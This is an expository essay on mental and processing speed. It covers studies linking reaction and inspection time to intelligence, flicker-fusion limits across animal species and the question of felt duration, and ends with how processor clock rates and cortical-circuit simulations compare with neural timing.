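In a simple reaction time task, a person makes one response to one signal. In a choice reaction time task, different signals call for different responses. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) measured both using a box with a screen and five buttons. For the simple task, people rested a finger on one button and pressed it whenever a zero appeared. For the choice task, they rested two fingers of each hand on the other four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. Thirty-year-olds averaged 290 ms on the simple task and 539 ms on the choice task.

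These reaction times include more than 100 ms for signals to travel from the eye and to the hand, and for the muscles to act. Inspection time leaves most of that out. The viewer sees two vertical lines, one clearly longer than the other, usually joined at the top like the Greek letter π. A moment later, a mask covers them with lines of equal length. The viewer then reports, without having to hurry, which line was longer. The score is the shortest exposure at which the viewer answers reliably.

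Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, found the exposure at which a viewer is right 75% of the time by adjusting it after every answer. The exposure started at 750 ms, fell by one step after a correct answer and rose by three after a wrong one. If the viewer is right with probability p, these changes balance on average when p = 3(1 − p), which gives p = 75%.

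The usual mask extends the shorter line further than the longer one, so the shorter line seems to move, and some people use the movement as a clue. To remove this clue, Tsukahara and colleagues staggered the lines and extended them up and down.

### How strong the link is

Psychologists measure the link between reaction or inspection time and intelligence test scores with a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is negative because people with shorter times tend to score higher. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship with these times accounts for.

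In 2001 Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford published results for 900 people aged about 56 from the west of Scotland. Scores on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning correlated −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with four-choice reaction time, so the two measures accounted for about 10% and 24% of the variation in scores. In 2017 Der and Deary reported similar correlations at three ages among 2,196 people from the same long-running project.

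*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. Correlations between speed and intelligence averaged about −0.24 across all measures of speed, ranging from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight responses. Many of the studies were small, and they often included students, who differ less in ability than the general population. This narrower range weakens the measured correlation, so *The Psychologist* treats averages like these as underestimates.

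The first studies of inspection time, which tested small groups with an unusually wide range of ability, overestimated how strongly it correlates with intelligence. In 1976 Ted Nettelbeck and M. Lally reported correlations of about −0.9. A 2001 meta-analysis by Grudnik and Kranzler, covering more than 4,100 people, found a correlation of −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for flaws such as unreliable measurement.

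| Measure | People | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time, age about 56 | 900 | −0.31 |
| Four-choice reaction time, age about 56 | 900 | −0.49 |
| Simple reaction time, ages 30, 50 and 69 | 2,196 | −0.27, −0.30, −0.32 |
| Four-choice reaction time, ages 30, 50 and 69 | 2,196 | −0.44, −0.47, −0.53 |
| Many speed measures, 172 studies | 53,542 | about −0.24 |
| Inspection time, meta-analysis | over 4,100 | −0.30 (corrected: −0.51) |

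If a test gives people different scores from one day to the next, its correlations with other measures shrink. The standard correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with itself on another occasion. Der and Deary give reliabilities of 0.67 for simple reaction time, 0.92 for choice reaction time and about 0.9 for the reasoning test. With these figures, the 2001 correlations become −0.40 for simple reaction time and −0.54 for choice reaction time. Choice reaction time therefore has the stronger measured correlation partly because it is more reliable.

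The reasoning test also allowed ten minutes for 65 questions. As Der and Deary point out, the score therefore partly depends on speed, which probably strengthens the correlation.

### Jensen's theory

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared factor general intelligence, or g. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that g comes largely from the speed of the brain as a whole, and he suggested that neurons cycle between more and less excitable states faster in some people than in others. Speed would help with reasoning because working memory, which holds a few items in mind during a task, loses its contents within seconds, and a faster brain can do more with them before they fade.

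*A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* (Coyle, 2017) describes how Jensen measured reaction time with a box on which eight buttons formed a semicircle around a "home" button. A person holds down the home button until one of the others lights up, then lets go and presses the lit one. Decision time runs from the light coming on to the finger lifting, and movement time runs from then until the press. Decision time predicts intelligence better than movement time does, and the correlation grows as the task becomes more complicated. In the most demanding version, three buttons light up at once, and the person has to press the one farthest from the other two.

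Decision time also grows with the number of possible responses. The participants in a 2017 experiment by Anna-Lena Schubert, described below, took 316 ms with one possible response, 383 ms with two and 477 ms with four. Each doubling adds one bit and took them about 80 ms longer on average. That is about 12 bits a second, close to Zheng and Meister's estimate for behavior in general. In the 1950s and 1960s, some psychologists expected intelligence to correlate with this extra time per bit but not with simple reaction time. Later work found that average reaction times, including simple reaction time, predict test scores better than the extra time per bit does.

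Direct measurements of nerves fit Jensen's theory poorly. *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* cites a 1992 paper in which T. E. Reed and Jensen reported that signals travel faster along a nerve pathway in the brains of more intelligent adults. In 1993 they reported that this speed and choice reaction time both correlate with intelligence but apparently not with each other. If fast nerves made people intelligent by speeding up their thinking, people with fast nerves should also react faster.

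### Attention, working memory and better evidence

Larson and Alderton sorted each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest and found that the slowest correlated best with intelligence, a pattern psychologists call the worst performance rule. Coyle attributes it to lapses of attention. Someone whose mind often wanders will occasionally respond very slowly, but can be as fast as anyone when paying full attention.

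The drift-diffusion model predicts the same pattern without any lapses, because when evidence builds up more slowly (a lower drift), the slowest responses are delayed most. The rule is therefore evidence against a simple difference in clock speed, but it doesn't show which alternative is right.

Tsukahara and colleagues tested the attention account on 293 people aged 18 to 35. They measured inspection time in three ways, along with attention control, reasoning, working memory and other kinds of speed. Inspection time correlated with reasoning, but not once they statistically controlled for attention control.

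They also asked people to watch an empty spot for up to 12 seconds and then identify a letter that flashed there for a quarter of a second. Inspection time predicted how much accuracy dropped as the wait grew longer, but the other speed measures didn't. A theory based on speed alone doesn't predict this. In an earlier study of only 25 people, Fox and colleagues had participants repeat speech aloud while judging the lines. When participants gave priority to the speech, the more intelligent ones did worse on the lines, as if they had moved their attention away more completely.

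Four of the six attention tasks in the 2025 study scored people by the shortest deadline they could meet, so a defender of Jensen could object that those tasks partly test speed. The researchers controlled for speed with separate tasks, but such controls are never perfect, and a correlational study can't show which ability comes first. Still, in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* (2001), Nettelbeck, who had helped introduce the inspection time measure, had already given up the idea that it reflects the speed of a single mechanism.

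Working memory capacity predicts intelligence at least as well as speed does, so the two can't be independent causes that each explain most of the differences in intelligence. Schubert and her coauthors suggest that quick processing shuts out irrelevant information sooner, leaving more room in working memory. Others think that speed and working memory capacity both depend on attention.

A third rival is the rate of evidence accumulation, or drift. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* treats drift as a measure of how fast a person takes in information. Calling it processing speed is slightly misleading, because drift also depends on the quality of the evidence. A brain that picks out relevant signals better has a higher drift even if its neurons are no faster at each step.

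### The timing of brain responses

If the whole brain runs faster in intelligent people, every stage of processing should finish sooner. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, tested this with scalp electrodes on 122 people aged 18 to 60. In two sessions about eight months apart, the participants did a choice reaction task, decided whether a digit belonged to a short list they had just seen, and judged whether two letters matched. They took intelligence tests in a separate session.

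The researchers timed five peaks in the averaged brain signal. Two come about 100 and 130 ms after the stimulus appears, around the time of the feedforward sweep. The other three come between about 200 and 400 ms, when the brain is selecting information and updating memory. These later peaks tended to come sooner in people with higher intelligence scores, with a correlation of −0.89. The early peaks showed a weaker tendency to come later in those people, with a correlation of +0.33. Intelligence correlated 0.43 with reaction speed.

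This result contradicts the idea of a faster brain overall, but the −0.89 is uncertain. It describes traits estimated by a statistical model that removes measurement error and task-specific effects, whereas earlier studies using raw timings found weak and inconsistent correlations. A simpler model gave −0.78, and the main model fell short of the researchers' own standard on one of their two measures of fit. The +0.33 is also uncertain because the early peaks had especially low reliabilities, from 0.27 to 0.42. A later review, *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, suggests that the faster late stages may reflect better-organized brain networks.

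### The nicotine experiment

Testing whether speed causes intelligence requires changing people's speed and seeing whether their intelligence scores change too. Nicotine offered a way to do this, because Stough, Mangan and colleagues (1995) had found in *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* that people had shorter inspection times after smoking a cigarette than after pretending to smoke one.

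In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine through the skin. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by the same team, describes a double-blind study in which 47 people each took part with nicotine and with a placebo. In the task with lists of digits, nicotine shortened reaction times (p = 0.026) and made the latest brain peak come earlier (p = 0.010). It had no significant effect on intelligence scores (p = 0.078). The researchers concluded that some structural property of the brain probably makes people both faster and more intelligent.

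The result counts against Jensen's theory, but a study of this size could easily have missed a small benefit. If nicotine made people faster by a third of the standard deviation between individuals, and the whole 0.43 correlation between speed and intelligence were causal, scores would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations, or two IQ points.

Faster responses may also come from trading accuracy for speed rather than from faster processing. According to Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability*, a Danish experiment with 24 non-smokers found that nicotine made people faster but less accurate. The earlier brain peak in the 2018 study suggests that the faster responses there did not come only from this trade-off.

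### Mental speed and age

The same ambiguity affects psychologists' claims about aging. Der and Deary's participants averaged 539 ms on the choice task at age 30 and 729 ms at 69. The British Academy describes choice reaction time as slowing steadily from early adulthood. *Mental speed is high until age 60* (von Krause, Radev and Voß, 2022) examines how much of this slowing comes from slower thinking.

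Researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to the responses of each of about 1.2 million people who had sorted words and pictures in an online test of racial bias. Their summary, *Mental speed across the life-span*, describes three trends. The time spent on things other than deciding, such as pressing the key, increases from about age 15. People also become more cautious from about 20 and wait for more evidence. The drift rate rises until about 30, stays fairly high through middle age and declines noticeably only after 60. Most of the slowing before 60 therefore comes from caution and slower movement.

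The study compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could have affected the result. It also used a single task. Malaz Boustani, an aging researcher, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the study couldn't separate normal aging after 60 from early Alzheimer's disease. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* combined many tasks and found that the drift also rose until about age 30 but then declined steadily until about 60.

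Age can also inflate the link between speed and intelligence. When Der and Deary pooled their three age groups, the correlation for choice reaction time was −0.58, stronger than in any one group, because older people both react more slowly and score lower.

### What the correlation implies for a much faster mind

These correlations come from a narrow range of speeds. About 95% of Der and Deary's 30-year-olds had choice reaction times between roughly 395 and 683 ms, a factor of 1.7. Simple reaction times rarely fell below 200 ms, and their link with test scores was weaker among high scorers.

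Extending the trend beyond that range gives absurd results. In this group, responding 72 ms faster went with about 4.4 more correct answers. If the trend is a straight line, someone ten times as fast as average would get 69 questions right on a test that has only 65, and someone a million times as fast would get just three more. If equal *ratios* of speed instead add equal numbers of correct answers, each halving of the time adds about 23, and a million-fold speedup adds more than 450. The two curves nearly coincide over a 1.7-fold range of speeds, so the data can't show which to prefer. The scores can't settle this either. Coyle notes that one reaction time can be twice another, but "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on an IQ scale because it has no true zero.

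The correlation is also a poor guide to what speeding up a whole mind would do. Faster people probably have better attention or less noisy evidence, while their neurons take about as long per step as anyone else's. A speedup would shorten every step without changing the capacity of working memory or the number of steps between lapses. On a test without a time limit, the sped-up mind should give the same answers in less time.

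A tenfold speedup would give people taking Der and Deary's ten-minute test the equivalent of a hundred minutes. The gain in score would depend on how many questions they miss because they run out of time, which researchers could measure by extending the limit. The nicotine experiment has little bearing on this because it made people only slightly faster, for one session.

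## How finely different animals resolve time

Species differ by a factor of several hundred in how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady to them, whereas healthy adults of the same age seldom differ by more than a factor of two in reaction time. A giant African snail sees a lamp as steady once it flashes more than about once every two seconds, while many flies can still see the flicker at 200 flashes a second.

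Biologists call this limit the critical flicker fusion frequency and measure it in hertz, or flashes per second. Because the limit rises with brightness, they use the highest value an animal reaches at any light level. For people it is around 60 Hz. Some writers have concluded that animals with much higher values experience the world in slow motion, which would mean that a fly fits far more seeing and thinking into a second than a person does.

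### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure this is to train the animal. Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, showed wild-caught blue tits two lamps, one flickering and one that looked steady. They hid a piece of peanut below the steady one because the birds were too wary of the flickering lamp to be trained to choose it. A bird that chose correctly four times out of five moved on to a faster flicker, in steps that shrank to 1 Hz near its limit. A bird that was only guessing would pass such a round about one time in five, so the averages are more reliable than any single bird's result.

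The other way is to record an electroretinogram, the voltage that the retina produces in response to light. The researcher speeds up the flashes until the voltage no longer follows them. The animal needs no training, and most of the data come from these recordings.

The two methods can give different results because the electroretinogram measures an early stage of vision. Later neurons add up signals over time, which smooths out flicker that the light receptors still detect. Electrical values are therefore an upper limit on what the animal can see. Boström and colleagues cite a limit of about 140 Hz for the pigeon's retina and 75 Hz for pigeons trained to respond to flicker. An experiment cited in *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues, 2022) found that colored flicker at 42.5 to 75 Hz affected people's attention even though they could not see the flicker.

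Yet Lafitte and colleagues found no overall difference between the methods when they compared many species. Most species have been studied only once, and the brightness of the light varies between studies, which could easily hide such a difference.

The fastest flicker an animal can see varies widely even within one species. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight: Individual variation in critical flicker fusion thresholds*, tested 88 people aged 18 to 35, who looked down a tube at a small white lamp and reported whether it flickered. Their limits averaged about 50 Hz and ranged from 34 to 61 Hz. When 49 of them returned for two more sessions, differences between people accounted for about 80% of the variation, so the limit is a fairly stable trait.

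### Comparing species

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected values for 34 vertebrates, from eels to starlings. They expected small animals with a fast metabolism to see faster, since such animals can turn quickly enough to make use of the information. Their best model, which explained 79% of the variation, amounts to

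flicker limit in Hz = 118.6 + 13.2 log₁₀(m) − 0.2M − 41.1D

where m is the resting metabolic rate in watts per gram of body weight, M is body mass in kilograms, and D is 1 for animals that are active in dim light and 0 for the rest. Dim light lowers the prediction by 41 Hz, and a tenfold lower metabolic rate lowers it by 13 Hz. The table compares the model with measurements.

| Animal | Light | Predicted | Measured | Method |
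|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokay gecko | dim | 32 Hz | 20 Hz | electrical |
| Rat | dim | 49 Hz | 39 Hz | electrical |
| Human | bright | 66 Hz | 60 Hz | behavior |
| Dog | bright | 80 Hz | 80 Hz | behavior |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | bright | 86 Hz | 120 Hz | electrical |
| American red squirrel | bright | 90 Hz | 60 Hz | electrical |
| Pied flycatcher | bright | 95 Hz | 138 Hz | behavior |

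The model separates dim-light animals from the others well, but its predictions for the two squirrels are off by about 30 Hz in opposite directions. Body mass matters less than the paper's title suggests. At 0.2 Hz per kilogram, mass makes too small a difference to measure between a 10-gram bird and a one-kilogram bird, so its effect must come mainly from a few very heavy animals, such as sea turtles.

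The flycatcher was not among the 34 species. Boström and colleagues later measured it, along with the collared flycatcher and the blue tit, and found averages of 128 to 138 Hz, 30 to 50% above the model's predictions. All three fly fast through dense woodland, and flycatchers catch insects in the air. But small size and flight are not enough to produce such fast vision. Boström, Haller and colleagues (2016) found a maximum of 93 Hz in the budgerigar, a small parrot, in *The flicker fusion frequency of budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) revisited*.

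Lafitte and colleagues' systematic review covers 200 measurements of 156 species. Insects averaged 151 Hz and birds 89 Hz. Fish, reptiles and mammals averaged between 42 and 52 Hz, and crustaceans, sharks and rays about 27 Hz. Many of the slowest species live in deep or murky water. The review's highest value, 300 to 500 Hz, is doubtful because it comes from a beetle's pit organ, a heat sensor rather than an eye, and the researchers who measured it did not consider it accurate.

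This review also found an effect of light level, but it found no effect of body size. It could have missed a weak one, because it grouped animals into broad size classes and had to leave insects out of that part of the analysis. Better-designed studies reported higher limits. Many older studies tested too few light levels to ensure that they measured the maximum, so some species with low values may be faster than those values suggest.

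The largest comparison so far covers 237 species. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), flying animals have limits about twice as high as non-flying ones, and predators that chase fast prey see faster than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* describes an exception, three Puerto Rican lizards that live in forest shade, partial shade and full sun but follow flicker almost equally well.

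### Why eyes differ in speed

Light starts a chain of chemical reactions in a photoreceptor, and the electrical response outlasts the flash. If the next flash arrives before the response has died away, the two overlap. A photoreceptor can be treated roughly as a leaky store with a time constant τ, like the neuron described earlier. If the light varies smoothly at f cycles a second, the variation that comes through is smaller by the factor

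1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

After a single stage with a time constant of 10 ms, 85% of the variation remains at 10 Hz, 26% at 60 Hz and 11% at 150 Hz. Real photoreceptors have several such stages in a row, so the signal falls off more steeply. The light looks steady when the remaining ripple is too small to distinguish from noise, so an eye has no built-in frame rate. Because f and τ appear only as a product, halving the time constant doubles the frequency at which the ripple shrinks to any given size.

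Eyes with short time constants need plenty of light. Photons arrive at random, so their counts vary by about their square root, as random spike counts do. A group of receptors that catches 10,000 photons a second catches about 100 in 10 ms, give or take 10%, and about 1,000 in 100 ms, give or take 3%. An animal in dim light therefore sees more clearly if it collects light for longer, but anything that moves is blurred. Rods, the receptors for night vision, take more than four times as long to recover from a flash as cones do. An eye can also gather more photons by pooling receptors over a wider area, which reduces sharpness, and Boström and colleagues expect that flycatchers have lost some sharpness this way.

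Temperature changes the time constant directly, because cold slows the reactions in the receptor. Swordfish follow squid several hundred meters down into water as cold as 3 °C. A modified eye muscle keeps their eyes and brain up to 10 to 15 °C warmer than the water. Fritsches, Brill and Warrant (2005) showed in *Warm eyes provide superior vision in swordfishes* that warming the retina greatly improves its ability to follow flicker. They concluded that at some depths swordfish resolve time more than ten times as finely as a fish whose eyes are at water temperature.

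Live Science's *Fish Eyes Adjust Shutter Speed to Track Prey* gives the limits as about 2 Hz at 6 °C and 40 Hz at 21 °C. A squid that darts past at one meter a second covers 50 cm during one cycle at 2 Hz, but only 2.5 cm at 40 Hz. Most reactions in living tissue speed up two- or threefold for every 10 °C, which would raise the limit only three- to fivefold over this range, not twentyfold. Warming probably also strengthens the retina's response, so that faster flicker still stands out from the noise. The fish uses energy to produce the heat, which helps only where there is enough light to see by.

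### The slow-motion claim

The idea that small animals see the world in slow motion spread with the 2013 comparison. Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World* compared their view with a bullet-dodging scene in an action film. Trinity College Dublin similarly claims of the 2026 results that animals experience "time itself at dramatically different speeds". Boström and colleagues published a video of two flies chasing each other, first at normal speed and then slowed to show how a flycatcher might see them.

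A flycatcher would see flies in slow motion only if the rest of its mind ran faster along with its vision, and a flicker test doesn't measure that. Similarly, a film shot at 120 frames a second looks slow only when played back at a lower rate. Played at 120 frames a second, it lasts as long as the real event and looks smoother.

In Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* (2020), Jason Schukraft asks the reader to imagine watching a fly while someone dims the lights. Dimming lowers the viewer's flicker limit and makes the fly harder to follow, but the fly doesn't seem to speed up, and its buzz keeps the same pitch. Crab spiders present a similar problem for the idea that the flicker limit sets the pace of experience. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders (Araneae)* reports that one pair of a crab spider's eyes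 stops following flicker just above 10 Hz and another pair at about 20 to 25 Hz. If the limit set the pace, the spider would have to experience time at two speeds at once.

### Flicker and the rate of thought

The flicker limit is closer to throughput than to latency. It measures how close together in time two events can be before the visual system merges them, not how long the brain takes to act on either one. People can see flicker with a period of 17 ms, but their fastest eye movements toward a picture of an animal begin about 120 ms after it appears.

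Brain rhythms, another measure of pace, have nearly the same timescale in mammals from mouse to whale, although brain size varies about ten-thousandfold, according to *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks*. Flicker limits in Healy and colleagues' mammals range from 33 Hz in the harp seal to 120 Hz in the ground squirrel.

The swordfish heats its brain as well as its eyes. In the connected pairs of cortical cells described earlier, a whole neural step took 1.8 ms at 30 °C and 1.4 ms at 36 °C. If fish neurons at lower temperatures sped up at the same rate, 15 °C of warming would make each step a little less than twice as fast. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests the heater speeds up the fish's thinking by a much smaller factor than it raises the flicker limit.

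Some animals with fast eyes react much faster than people. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, cites assassin flies, which need only 6 to 9 ms to process an image and prepare a response. At 1.4 ms a step, that is enough time for four to six neural steps in a row. The fly is fast largely because it uses so few steps, which leaves little room for deliberation.

### Whether time feels longer

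Felt duration is how long an experience seems to last while it is happening. It differs from judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed and can be wrong without changing the experience. Felt duration matters to people who compare the welfare of different species. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* argues that if a second feels longer to a songbird or honeybee than to an animal with slower perception, a second of equally intense pain may contain more suffering.

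Schukraft argues for a link on evolutionary grounds. Fast vision uses energy, so natural selection should favor it only in animals that can act on what they see. A ground squirrel that spots a hawk has to judge whether the hawk has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. If those decisions are conscious, fast vision would be of little use unless they kept up with it. A tsetse fly, whose responses are probably mostly fixed, could benefit from fast vision without any change in its experience. Schukraft also notes that people need about the same gap between two signals to tell which came first, whether they hear, see or feel them, which hints at a shared pace across the senses.

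Much of this case depends on whether the quick decisions are conscious. A person pulls a hand off a hot stove before feeling the pain, and animals could likewise react to what they see before they are conscious of it.

Experiments on whether people can briefly resolve time more finely have had mixed results. Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman dropped 20 volunteers 31 meters into a net to find out whether fear slows time down. The volunteers judged their own fall to have lasted 36% longer than other people's. But they could not read digits that alternated on a display too fast to read normally, which they should have been able to do if they had seen the world in slow motion. Nobuhiro Hagura and colleagues found that in the moments before people made a rapid reaching movement, flicker seemed slower to them and they picked out more letters from a rapid stream.

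The falling experiment may show either that flicker tests miss changes in felt duration or that the volunteers only remembered the fall as longer. Schukraft estimates a 71% chance that felt duration differs between species and, if it does, a 55% chance that flicker limits track felt duration under ideal conditions. Together, these estimates give a 39% chance that both are true.

Mogensen examines what felt duration could consist of. On one theory, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events. This fits the falling experiment, since thoughts can speed up without vision becoming any faster, but for the same reason flicker limits play no role in the theory. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Evidence for frames includes the wagon-wheel illusion, in which a spinning wheel can seem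 to turn backward even when people watch it directly in steady light. But estimates of the frame rate range from about two to about ten per second, far below the human flicker limit of 60 Hz, so that limit doesn't measure the frame rate even if experience does come in frames.

Mogensen mainly concludes that felt duration would not matter to welfare on either theory. A pain doesn't get worse just because other thoughts pass more quickly alongside it. Extra frames could make it worse if there were unconscious gaps between frames, but only because the pain would then fill more clock time. If each frame lasts x ms and each gap y ms, filling the gaps multiplies the time in pain by at most 1 + y/x, so the pain could at most double if frames and gaps were equally long.

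*The subject in subjective time*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a common argument for counting felt time, which is that people already measure happiness and suffering subjectively. According to the reply, this argument leaves out the possibility that time matters because it determines how much of an experience there is.

Researchers have begun to look for better measures than flicker. Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth propose comparing how different species combine their senses into a single moment and how often each species updates it (LSE, *New paper explores how animals experience time*, 2026). Their evidence would include perceptual illusions, which depend on how the brain combines signals as well as on how fast the eye responds.

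## What a processor does in one clock cycle

Processor clocks became about 4,000 times as fast between 1971 and 2008 but have sped up little since. Many operations take several clock cycles, and some take hundreds, so clock rate is a poor guide to how quickly a computer completes a chain of steps that depend on one another.

### From a transistor to an instruction

To switch a transistor, the circuit before it has to push charge onto its control terminal. This takes roughly

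τ = CV/I

where C is the capacitance to fill, V is the supply voltage and I is the current available. *Sub-5 nm Gate-All-Around InP Nanowire Transistors Towards High-Performance Devices* (2023) uses this delay as its measure of switching speed. Smaller transistors need less charge, so they switch sooner. *Computational Design of Two-Dimensional MoSi2N4 Family Field-Effect Transistor* (2025) lists delays of 0.06 to 0.6 ps (trillionths of a second) for transistors that exist only in simulation.

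Transistors work in groups called logic gates. The simplest gate, the inverter, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Designers measure gate delay as the time one inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. *COMPOSE* (2026) gives this delay as about 30 ps for the 65 nm generation of chips and less than 10 ps for the 7 nm generation. A clock cycle at 3 GHz lasts 333 ps, which is long enough for more than 30 of these delays on a 7 nm chip.

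Some of that time goes into running the clock itself. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* (Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, 2002) puts this overhead at 1.8 gate delays per cycle. Storing each stage's result takes 1.0 of them, and the other 0.8 allow for the clock signal reaching different parts of the chip at slightly different times.

A processor can usually add two whole numbers in one cycle. The Alpha 21264, a fast processor from around 2000, took one cycle for this, but it took four to add two numbers with fractional parts, 12 to divide them and 18 to find a square root.

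Cutting the work into shorter stages speeds up the clock but doesn't necessarily speed up the calculation. The Alpha did about 17.4 gate delays of useful work per cycle. With 6, its clock would run about 2.5 times as fast, but by the researchers' figures a fractional addition would need 12 cycles instead of four. Including the overhead, each addition would take 94 gate delays instead of 77, so a chain of additions that each need the previous result would take 22% longer. Additions that don't depend on one another can overlap, so their throughput would still rise.

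### Clock rates from 1971 to today

The Intel 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, appeared in 1971 with a clock rate of up to 740 kHz. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) gives its speed as 60,000 instructions a second, or about 12 cycles per instruction. According to *45-year CPU evolution* (2018), clock rates then grew by about 25% a year and reached 3 GHz by 2008.

Faster transistors account for only part of the growth in clock speed. Intel's processors went from 33 MHz in 1990 to 2 GHz in 2002, a factor of 60. Hrishikesh and colleagues attribute a factor of about eight to faster gates and a factor of seven to shorter pipeline stages, which cut the clock cycle from 84 gate delays to 12. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that the processors of 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz without the shorter stages.

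For a long time, chips could run faster without producing much more heat per unit area. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is the clock rate. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) lists the effects of making each generation of transistors 30% smaller in every dimension. The middle column of the table follows those rules, and the last column shows what happens if the voltage can't fall.

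| Quantity | Voltage falls by 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage, V | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Clock rate, f | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.48 | × 0.98 |
| Area per transistor | × 0.49 | × 0.49 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 |

Under Dennard's rules, each generation doubled the number of transistors on a chip and ran them 40% faster for the same power. But a transistor needs a minimum voltage to turn on, and lowering this threshold makes it leak more current when off. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown of the rules to around 2006 and puts the practical limit on clock rates near 4 GHz.

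Manufacturers had never followed the rules exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts for many years because other chips used it, and they raised clock rates faster than the gates alone allowed. Danowitz and colleagues found that the power per square millimeter of processor rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. In 2004 Intel canceled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

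Manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Suppose halving the clock rate lets a designer cut the voltage by 30%. Each core then uses about a quarter of the power, so two of them complete as many instructions per second as one core at the original rate, for half the power. But a program in which every step needs the result of the one before can use only one of these slower cores, so it takes twice as long.

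Single cores have continued to improve, mainly because designers gave them larger caches and more circuits that work side by side. Their clock speeds have risen much less. Intel rates its 2024 desktop processor, the Core i9-14900KS, at up to 6.2 GHz, but processors often reach their top speeds only when most of their cores are idle. AI chips have slower clocks and far more arithmetic circuits. Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 at up to 1.41 GHz, and Graphcore's Bow chip runs at 1.85 GHz.

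### Waiting for data

A processor can do arithmetic only on data that has reached it. The table shows how long some common operations take. The first three rows use the figures from Dean and Eshelman given earlier, and the last two come from *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025).

| Operation | Time | Cycles at 3 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 1.5 ns | 4 to 5 |
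| Fetch from the nearest cache | 0.5 to 1.5 ns | 2 to 5 |
| Fetch from main memory | 100 ns | 300 |
| Send a message to another computer over a fast network | 500 to 5,000 ns | 1,500 to 15,000 |
| Start a routine on a graphics processor | at least 2,500 ns | at least 7,500 |

A program that reads a chain of items in main memory, where each item contains the address of the next, can take only about 10 million steps a second on a 3 GHz processor. A faster clock would hardly speed it up. Danowitz and colleagues note that the delay in reaching main memory has fallen only slowly, so doubling the clock rate generally doesn't double a processor's performance.

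Distance also limits what a processor can do in one cycle. Light travels 10 cm in one 3 GHz cycle, and a signal in a copper cable travels about 5 cm. In the thin wires on a chip, resistance slows signals much further, so designers often allow several cycles for a long trip. If a memory chip is 10 cm from the processor, the round trip through copper takes 1.3 ns of the 100 ns needed for a fetch. The rest is spent finding and reading the data. Between two machines 50 m apart, the round trip alone takes about 2,000 cycles.

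Signals travel more than 100 million times slower in the brain than in a processor, but each neural step also lasts much longer. At 0.85 m/s, a spike in a thin cortical axon travels 8.5 mm in 10 ms. The distance a signal can travel per step is therefore not much shorter in a brain than in a processor.

### Simulating a square millimeter of cortex

A good way to compare the speed of brains and digital hardware is to simulate a brain circuit on the hardware, so that both do the same job. Comparing a clock cycle with a spike reveals little about which does a given job faster. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the circuit beneath one square millimeter of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Researchers have since competed to run it faster.

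The model's neurons are leaky integrators like the one described earlier, and they fire 3.2 times a second on average. The computer advances the whole network in steps of 0.1 ms. It must finish each step before starting the next, because the shortest synaptic delay is also 0.1 ms and a spike can affect other neurons one step later. Simulating one second of activity therefore takes 10,000 consecutive steps, which together involve about 770 million neuron updates and 960 million deliveries of a spike to a synapse.

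When the model first appeared, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. The table shows later results, all from Senk and colleagues except the last.

| Year | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 servers with ordinary processors | 2.47 s |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a machine made of thousands of small processors | 20 s |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with better software | 1 s |
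| 2021 | two servers with 128 cores each | 0.53 s |
| 2023 | one graphics card | 0.27 s |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 s |
| 2026 | four Graphcore chips | 0.044 s |

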